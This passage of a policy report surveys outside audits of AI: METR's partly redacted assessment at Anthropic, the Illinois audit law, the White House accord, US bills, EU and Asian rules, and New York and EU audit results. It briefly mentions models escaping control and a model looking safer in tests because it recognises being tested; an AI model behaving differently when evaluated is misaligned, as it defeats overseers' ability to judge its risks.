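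The concern about redactions soon proved justified. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic had also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. The assessment ran from August to late October, beginning before the new arrangement and ending two weeks after Anthropic announced that the arrangement had started. METR staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

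Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and METR could still publish its main conclusions. But readers had to take those conclusions largely on trust, so METR's independence matters even more.

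Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to rely on evaluators in this way. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so Cotra wants the evidence to be public, where other researchers can argue about it. This objection is stronger than the one about Friday drinks because it would apply even to an evaluator with no ties to the company.

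METR's publications are the best reply to all these critics. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic gave it more access afterwards. In its public August report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, which was less certain, and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

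Outsiders without access could not have made these criticisms, and a captured evaluator would probably have kept quiet. Still, this record covers one evaluator at one company over a few months, whereas Andersen had audited Enron for well over a decade before the scandal.

Evaluators need to question staff, so keeping them out of the building is unattractive. A developer could instead let one team gather evidence on site for a limited period and have a second team, based elsewhere, write the conclusions. The second team would have fewer friends among the developer's staff and so would feel less pressure to soften its findings.

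Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but the comparison omits the supervisors' legal powers. A bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Gyges notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. Legal powers don't guarantee strict supervision, though. A 2009 review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the financial crisis found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks.

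*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for future legislation. A law could stop a developer from removing an evaluator it disliked. It could also give a regulator the unredacted report, so that someone other than the evaluator and the company could judge whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusion.

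## Laws and agreements that call for outside assessment

In July 2026 Illinois passed the first US law that requires frontier AI developers to hire outside auditors, though it doesn't entitle the state to see the full report. In September six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors, and several bills in Congress would require them to. The European Union's AI Act requires outside assessment of some AI products, but far fewer than people often assume. The rules differ most in the standard the assessor holds the company to, which in several of them is the company's own plan.

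### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July, after it passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois went further by adding a yearly independent audit.

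The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning, and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because the first condition measures computation rather than capability, a company that trained an equally capable model with fewer calculations might not need an audit.

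The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts later. A company must retain an auditor every year starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which requires it to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model,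 send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and make no misleading statements about these risks.

The plan has to explain how the developer identifies dangerous abilities, but the developer sets its own limits. An Illinois auditor must check whether the developer kept to those limits, but not whether they were safe. The auditor's report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, so a good auditor could still expose a plan that nobody at the company has the authority to enforce.

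The developer chooses the auditor and may pay for the work, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other, a term the Act doesn't define. The term clearly covers shareholdings, but it's much less clear whether it covers commercial ties such as Accenture's partnership with Anthropic. The Act doesn't limit how long an auditor can keep the same client, and it doesn't stop the auditor from selling that client advice.

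The Act gives auditors fairly broad access. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. But the Act mentions only "materials", so an auditor who wanted to question an engineer or run new tests on a model might have to argue that the word covers this.

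Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general are also guaranteed only a redacted copy. Nobody in government has to read the full version when it is new, but an investigator might be able to obtain it later, because the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

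A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own plan or fails to publish a required document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. The Act doesn't let the state halt a model because of a bad audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit, which relies on direct evidence rather than the company's word, costs $1 million or more, so the first fine would be no larger than the cost of the audit. A developer that cared only about money might skip the first audit, though the later fines and the publicity would make this a poor long-term plan.

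A common objection to mandatory audits is that the profession they need doesn't exist. The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", the US name for the rules on auditing financial accounts. Frontier AI has no equivalent. An auditor can use the financial rules to plan the work and document evidence, but not to judge whether a test for biological risks was any good.

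This objection is serious, but it doesn't show that the law is unworkable. The legislature left almost 18 months between the signing and the first audits. Few companies meet both the computing and the revenue thresholds, and checking whether a company followed a written plan is easier than judging whether its models are safe. The greater danger is that companies will find auditors too easily, because nobody has to approve an auditor before the work begins. The Act requires only "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring people who understand frontier safety. California and Virginia have addressed that problem with rules for auditors.

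Illinois can also let developers follow a federal rule instead of the state Act if that rule requires equivalent incident reporting and third-party audits. Breaking the federal rule would then count as breaking the Illinois Act. The White House accord probably couldn't qualify, because it contains no incident-reporting requirement.

### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump had ordered federal agencies to use for AI the same day. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives nearly the whole text, which calls on each company to provide four layers of controls and audits:

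1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that the models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

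The external auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", which makes the company's intentions the standard. Suppose a company sets up its monitoring to raise an alarm when an AI agent sends more than 10,000 requests to an outside website. If the alarm reliably sounds above that limit, the control is operating as intended, even if an agent could do a lot of damage with 9,000 requests.

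The accord doesn't state how often the auditor should return. The reports go to the board committee, and neither the public nor the government has a right to see them. A company that breaks its promise faces no penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon are among the companies that didn't sign.

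On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and agreed on deadlines for the accord, which originally had none. By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports.

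The auditor may therefore arrive a month before the company has settled the standards for the controls that the auditor will assess. Starting early could help if the auditor uses the time to learn how the company works, but an auditor that comments on the draft standards may later have to judge its own advice. The job has also become less clear, because the White House's December statement describes an external auditor hired to "monitor model safety", which sounds like continuous work on the models, whereas the accord describes assessments of the company's controls.

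The most common criticism of the accord is that almost anyone could serve as an assessor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the criticism follows directly from the accord's text. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects more broadly that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Even a perfectly independent auditor can't fix that, because the company can leave its riskiest work out of the contract.

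Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Public deadlines make it easy to see which companies have failed to hire an auditor, but they don't help identify those that have hired a bad one.

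### Bills in Congress

The accord says it may "make sense to codify" its steps in law. The main federal proposal for a similar law is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and others on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

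The FRONTIER bill grew out of a much larger draft, the Great American AI Act, released in June. That 269-page draft would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. FRONTIER's sponsors moved the parts on audits and transparency into a separate bill with support from both parties.

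FRONTIER uses the same computing threshold as Illinois, 10²⁶ operations, and gives larger developers more duties. Unlike Illinois, it would require the independent verifiers to have a licence and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. Both set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

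Rep. Obernolte's office says the bill would create a uniform national standard for audits, to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Depending on its final wording, the bill could displace the Illinois audits before anyone has performed one. That would be a good trade if licensed verifiers were more competent and independent, but a bad one if Congress displaced the state's duty and the first licences then took years to issue.

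CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports the plan for outside reviews. Germer (2026) raises an accountant's objection in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calling the bill a meaningful step but asking for records made at the time of each decision and more truly independent verification. Without such records, oversight begins too late, because an auditor who arrives a year after a launch has to rely on what people say they remember about the meeting that approved it.

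Anthropic has been circulating a bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine the developer and its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A register identifies the evaluators to the public. They wouldn't need a licence, which would require someone to check that they can do the work and would let the licensing body revoke it if they did the work badly.

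Like the Illinois law, the draft would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. If "completing" means finishing the whole assessment, an evaluator who found the danger in the first week of a three-month job could legally wait until the end to report it. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they have good reason to believe one has occurred, and 24 hours if it threatens someone's life.

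Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harming more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded control. The draft would also override some state laws. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it is much weaker than FRONTIER and might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic has defended the proposals as sensible policies it has advocated since June, but it agreed to revise the draft after the criticism, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

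### Most high-risk systems in Europe need no outside audit

Under the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, most "high-risk" AI systems don't need an outside audit. Article 43 lets the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, do the assessment itself.

The AI Act's high-risk category has two parts. The first covers AI in products regulated by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. These systems count as high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment under those laws, and the assessor then checks the AI Act's requirements at the same time. The second part, known as Annex III, lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Providers assess their own systems in seven of these areas, while biometric systems may require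 outside assessment by a notified body.

| Example | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | The provider |
| Software that scores people's creditworthiness | The provider |
| A face-recognition system for a private company | The provider, if it fully applies the EU's official standards; otherwise a notified body |
| A face-recognition system for the police | The same, except that a public authority takes the notified body's place |
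| AI that reads scans, in a medical device that already needs outside assessment | A notified body for medical devices |
| A chatbot that suggests recipes | Nobody, because it isn't high-risk |

A provider that assesses itself checks its quality-management system, technical documents and development process against the EU AI Act. It then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the system and keeps the documents for ten years. National authorities can later ask for those documents and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The risk of a fine gives providers a reason to be careful, but no outsider has to check the system before it goes on sale. A provider may also decide that a system in a listed area isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but the provider must document its reasons.

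A notified body reviews the quality-management system and the technical documents, gets access to the training and test data, and can run its own tests. If it has tried all other reasonable ways of checking the system, it can also ask for the trained model and its parameters. A certificate lasts at most four years for systems listed in Annex III and five for regulated products, with periodic audits of the quality system during that time. If a system fails the assessment, the provider doesn't get a certificate and can't legally sell the system. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

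Lawmakers relied on self-assessment for a practical reason. According to a recital in the Act, certifiers had experience mainly with product safety, and other AI systems pose different risks, so outside assessment should be limited at first. The Commission can later extend it to the other seven areas, but must consider whether there are enough notified bodies. A shortage of assessors thus influenced which systems need outside assessment. The resulting list may not be the right one. A biased hiring tool can harm thousands of applicants, who are badly placed to notice, whereas someone misidentified by a camera may learn of the error when police act on it.

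### Notified bodies and late standards

A company that wants to become a notified body applies to an authority in its own member state. The authority checks its competence, insurance, security, and independence from the providers it will assess and their competitors. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects, an accredited body can start after two weeks, and one that has shown its competence in another way can start after two months. The Commission publishes the names in a database called NANDO. Applicants from outside the EU generally need their country to have an agreement with the EU.

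Designating an assessor is quick on paper, but the process can't begin until a member state has appointed the authority that runs it, and several states were late. When the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules in November 2025, it cited delays in designating assessors as one reason. Bodies that already assess medical devices or lifts can't start assessing AI until an authority has checked that they have the necessary expertise.

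The Commission's other reason was that the standards weren't ready. The Act states its requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a provider that follows the standard can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the law. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were originally due to finish in April 2025 but missed that date, and later adopted emergency measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

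The EU responded with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the dates. The rules for Annex III systems, originally due on 2 August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Providers of biometric systems can assess themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards or substitute specifications that the Commission may write. Until one or the other exists, they have to use a notified body. A further delay to the standards, which are already late, would therefore send more work to assessors who are already scarce, while standards that arrive on time would allow many of these providers to avoid outside assessment.

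### The Code of Practice

The AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems, so none of this applies to a frontier model as such. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The provider must evaluate such a model, but the Act leaves open whether outsiders take part.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A company doesn't need external evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a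 public call open for 20 working days. In that second case, it has to take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception saves effort on minor updates, but the company makes the comparison, and a new model may look safer in the company's tests simply because it is better at recognising when it is being tested. The second exception is sensible because evaluators are in short supply, and an absolute rule could keep a model off the market only because all of them were busy. But the fewer evaluators there are, the easier it is for a company to go without one. A company might also deter evaluators by offering too little time or access, though the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, could question whether the company's search was genuine.

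The company gives the AI Office a report on each model, including any reports by external evaluators. If it used none, it must explain why. The public may get only a summary. Signatories also agree to give some independent evaluators free access to models after release, including versions with fewer safeguards. They agree not to retaliate against these evaluators for good-faith research.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with the Act but can show compliance another way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the company's documents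 don't establish whether it complies or if a systemic risk needs investigation. This power may matter more than the Code's clause, because the company can't avoid an evaluation by citing a shortage of evaluators.

### China and South Korea

China requires a security assessment before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which covers most chatbots. The company can carry out the assessment itself or hire a third party, and then submits the results to the internet regulator. A national standard sets numerical pass marks, such as requiring at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers to test questions to be acceptable. The criteria cover political content, discrimination and privacy, among other things, so a model can fail for an answer that would be legal elsewhere. Officials can refuse to register the service, so the assessment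 has far more force than any promise to hire an auditor, even though it doesn't have to involve an independent one.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is less strict. Developers of the largest systems, defined by a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. Companies should try to obtain certification beforehand for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and hiring, but certification isn't required. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

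The table leaves out the American bills, whose terms may still change.

| Rule | Who needs assessment | Who assesses | Against what | How often | Who sees the result | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act (audits from 2028) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | An auditor the developer chooses and may pay | The Act's duties and the developer's own safety plan | Yearly | The public and the state, with redactions | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
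| White House accord | Six signatories | An external auditor or evaluator; no stated qualifications | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Not stated | A committee of the company's board | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act, most Annex III systems (from December 2027) | Providers of systems for hiring, credit and other listed uses | The provider itself | The Act's requirements | Before sale and after substantial changes | Authorities on request | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
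| EU AI Act, notified-body route (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Some biometric systems and AI in some regulated products | A notified body, or a public authority for police and migration uses | The Act's requirements, usually through standards | Before sale, after substantial changes and on renewal | The provider and, on request, authorities | No certificate, so no legal sale; fines as above |
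| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | External evaluators, with two exceptions | The model's systemic risks | For each new model, unless an exception applies | The AI Office; sometimes a public summary | The Commission can investigate and fine under the Act |
| China's generative AI rules | Public services that could influence opinion | The provider or a third party, with official review | National security and content standards | Before launch | The internet regulator | Officials can refuse registration |
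| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers of the largest systems | The developer itself | The Act's risk-management duties | Throughout the system's life | The science ministry | Corrective orders, then fines up to 30 million won |

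## What the first mandatory algorithm audits achieved

Audits under the Illinois law won't start until 2028, but New York City already requires audits of some hiring tools, and the European Union requires them of the largest online platforms. Auditors have produced enough reports under both laws for researchers to judge how thorough the audits were.

### New York's bias audits

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required New York City employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year. The employer hires the auditor, posts a summary of the results on its website and tells applicants that it uses the tool.

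The audit is mostly one calculation, repeated for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 27 of 100 women. The selection rates are 30% and 27%. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.27 ÷ 0.30, or 0.9. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb.

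Local Law 144 has no pass mark. An employer can keep using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.5 as long as it publishes the figure, although publishing it could lead to a lawsuit under other discrimination laws. The required calculation also leaves out age and disability.

Employers have a lot of freedom to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only the one that gives the score more weight than the interview would need an audit.

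*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether job seekers could find employers' audit reports and notices. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for them from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the law's definition. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't check this, so Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit shows neither compliance nor a violation. The study was also early, and its sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates.

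The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits and then not published them. Withholding an audit could be rational, since the maximum fine is theoretically $547,500 a year, according to Wright and colleagues, while a discrimination case could cost far more.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so at least some employers published unflattering numbers. This finding is compatible with the earlier result, because each audit contains many ratios and the later collection was much larger.

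Gerchick and colleagues had more serious doubts about the data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and the calculation leaves those people out. In the example above, suppose the tool had also screened 25 people of unknown sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 27 out of 125, or 21.6%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.72. The researchers made this kind of worst-case calculation for the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

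Employers may also use "test data" when they don't have enough real applicants. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Random scores don't differ systematically between groups, so the tool would have looked fair in that audit however biased it was.

### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. This makes little sense for hiring tools, because an applicant who never learns about a tool can't complain about it.

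In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the city had found one. The auditors made 13 recommendations. The city promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

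The law did change some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some had backed away from AI hiring tools even without enforcement, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using them for jobs in the city. Nobody knows whether this reduced discrimination, because the people who replaced the software may be more biased.

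### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act is much stricter. Article 37 requires a yearly audit of every online platform or search engine that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company therefore can't avoid the audit by describing its software differently. The auditor must give reasonable rather than limited assurance on whether the company meets its obligations under the Act, from labelling advertisements to reducing risks to elections.

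The platform chooses and pays the auditor. It must provide the necessary data, publish the report, and either follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why not. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services in the previous year, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years.

The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, one of the most frequent auditors under the New York law, audited Wikipedia.

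The table shows how the auditors judged individual obligations. The pass and fail rates come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) and leave out obligations that the auditors declined to judge. The first-round figure in the last column is based on counts in Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026).

| Round | Passed | Passed with comments | Failed | Declined to judge |
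|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (19 services) | 72% | 17% | 11% | 8% of all applicable obligations |
| 2025 (23 services) | 79% | 15% | 6% | No overall figure; highest at Facebook, Instagram and Zalando |

Zornetta lists only 39 obligations as "not compliant" in the first round, about 3% of those the auditors judged. Another 93 were "partly compliant". Together they make up 11%, which matches KPMG's failure rate, so the two sources probably differ only in how they label partial compliance.

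KPMG describes the second round of audits as a steady improvement. Some of the improvement was probably real, but KPMG is one of the auditors, the second round included four new platforms, and one platform's results improved after it replaced its auditor.

Auditors gave most services a negative overall opinion in both rounds, including 19 of the 23 in the second. Zornetta notes that they found material inaccuracies in nearly all the platforms' public disclosures, which outsiders previously had no reliable way to check.

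But the auditors failed platforms much more often on some duties than on others. In the second round, they failed 43% of the platforms on the duty to tell people promptly what happened to content they reported, up from 15% a year earlier. They failed only 5% on the duty to identify the risks their services pose to society. An auditor can tell from a timestamp that a message arrived late, but has no accepted test for whether a platform has properly assessed its effect on elections.

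### Risk assessments and recommender systems

Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks. They seldom asked whether the platform had found the right risks. FTI Consulting, the only auditor to fail a platform on these duties, found that X hadn't properly examined how its recommendations, content moderation and advertising affected the risks.

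X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on risk, citing the Commission's continuing investigation. It hired a different auditor, BDO, for the second round. BDO followed guidance from an accounting industry group and gave no verdict on obligations that the Commission was investigating. In the first round, auditors had given no verdict on four other platforms' risk duties for the same reason.

The firms argue that the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. Holznagel (2025) replies in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that nothing in Article 37 lets an auditor skip an obligation under investigation. Holznagel has the better argument, because an auditor can reach a conclusion on the available evidence and state that the Commission may know more. Skipping these obligations leaves the audits without conclusions where there is most reason to suspect a problem.

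Auditors also let platforms define many of their own duties. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, so EY used Meta's definitions of unclear terms. For example, Facebook had to handle complaints in a "timely" way, which Meta defined as within 72 hours. An auditor who accepts that definition can check whether Facebook met the deadline, but not whether the deadline was reasonable. Publishing the definition was still useful, because regulators and users can now dispute it.

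The audits were weaker still on recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see. In its YouTube report, EY declined to give any "assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compares how auditors tested the same duties at four social media platforms. For the duty to let users change how recommendations work, EY checked that YouTube's recommendations changed when a user changed the settings, while at Facebook and Instagram it checked that the option existed and was easy to reach. KPMG reported that it couldn't tell whether TikTok's controls had worked throughout the year, because it lacked evidence about all the changes to the system.

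TikTok's auditor reached negative conclusions where it admitted limits on what it could check, while YouTube's and Meta's auditors reached positive ones even though those systems were similarly hard to check. TikTok's negative results may therefore reflect its auditor's demand for better evidence rather than worse controls at the company.

Platforms also must not show ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. EY accepted the ages users had given Meta as the measure of certainty, so showing such ads to a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would pass the audit.

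Solarova and colleagues suggest that auditors create simulated users and record what the platform shows them. For example, an auditor could set up accounts that behave like 13-year-olds and compare the advertisements they see with those shown to adult accounts. This would test the system's behaviour instead of its paperwork, though it wouldn't reveal why the system chose an advertisement.

In the second round, auditors failed no platform on its recommender duties, but KPMG reports that many platforms still gave too little detail about how their systems weigh different factors. The platforms' own risk assessments may not have improved much. *From First to Second Iteration*, a comparison by the European advocacy groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress in how platforms addressed risks to elections and public debate.

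### What the Commission did with the reports

According to Albert, as of December 2025 the Commission hadn't said whether auditors may withhold verdicts during investigations. That month the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, but it based the decision on its own findings. Its investigation into how X manages risks to society was still open.

FTI's audit of X suggests that even a relatively tough auditor can miss problems. Zornetta notes that FTI passed X on giving researchers access to public data, although the Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary conclusion.

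The Commission also cited an audit as a reason to withhold information, although audit reports are meant to help the public judge platforms. When someone requested a platform's risk assessment, the Commission refused, and it later argued that releasing the document could have undermined an audit then in progress. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, was not convinced.

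### Audit washing or bad design?

Critics use the term "audit washing" for an audit that makes a company look trustworthy without seriously examining it. Gerchick and colleagues found several New York audits that fit this description. One vendor said its audit had ensured its screening features were free of bias, but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group and the amount of missing data. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

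The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that badly designed assessments can protect companies more than people, citing the New York law. It thinks the law was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It also warns that assessors could overlook the most important causes of risk or the harms that affect people most. These warnings imply that a useful audit should examine what makes a system dangerous, cover the harms people actually suffer, and protect the people at risk more than the company's reputation. The New York audits often fail to do the first two, because they reduce hiring discrimination to a few ratios and leave out disability and age.

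The usual reply is that these laws were badly designed and a better one would work, which is largely right for New York. Employers could decide that the law didn't cover them, the city kept no central collection of audits, and nobody had to fix a biased tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the rules left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool and what evidence to collect. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose firm sells software for complying with the law, discuss limitations in the law's data requirements and in the groups it covers.

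The Comptroller's review is the best evidence for this reply, because state auditors found many more potential violations under the same law. Many of the other problems also have fairly simple remedies. Wright and colleagues would base coverage on what a tool does, not on how an employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit audits to a public archive in a standard format and keep old audits available.

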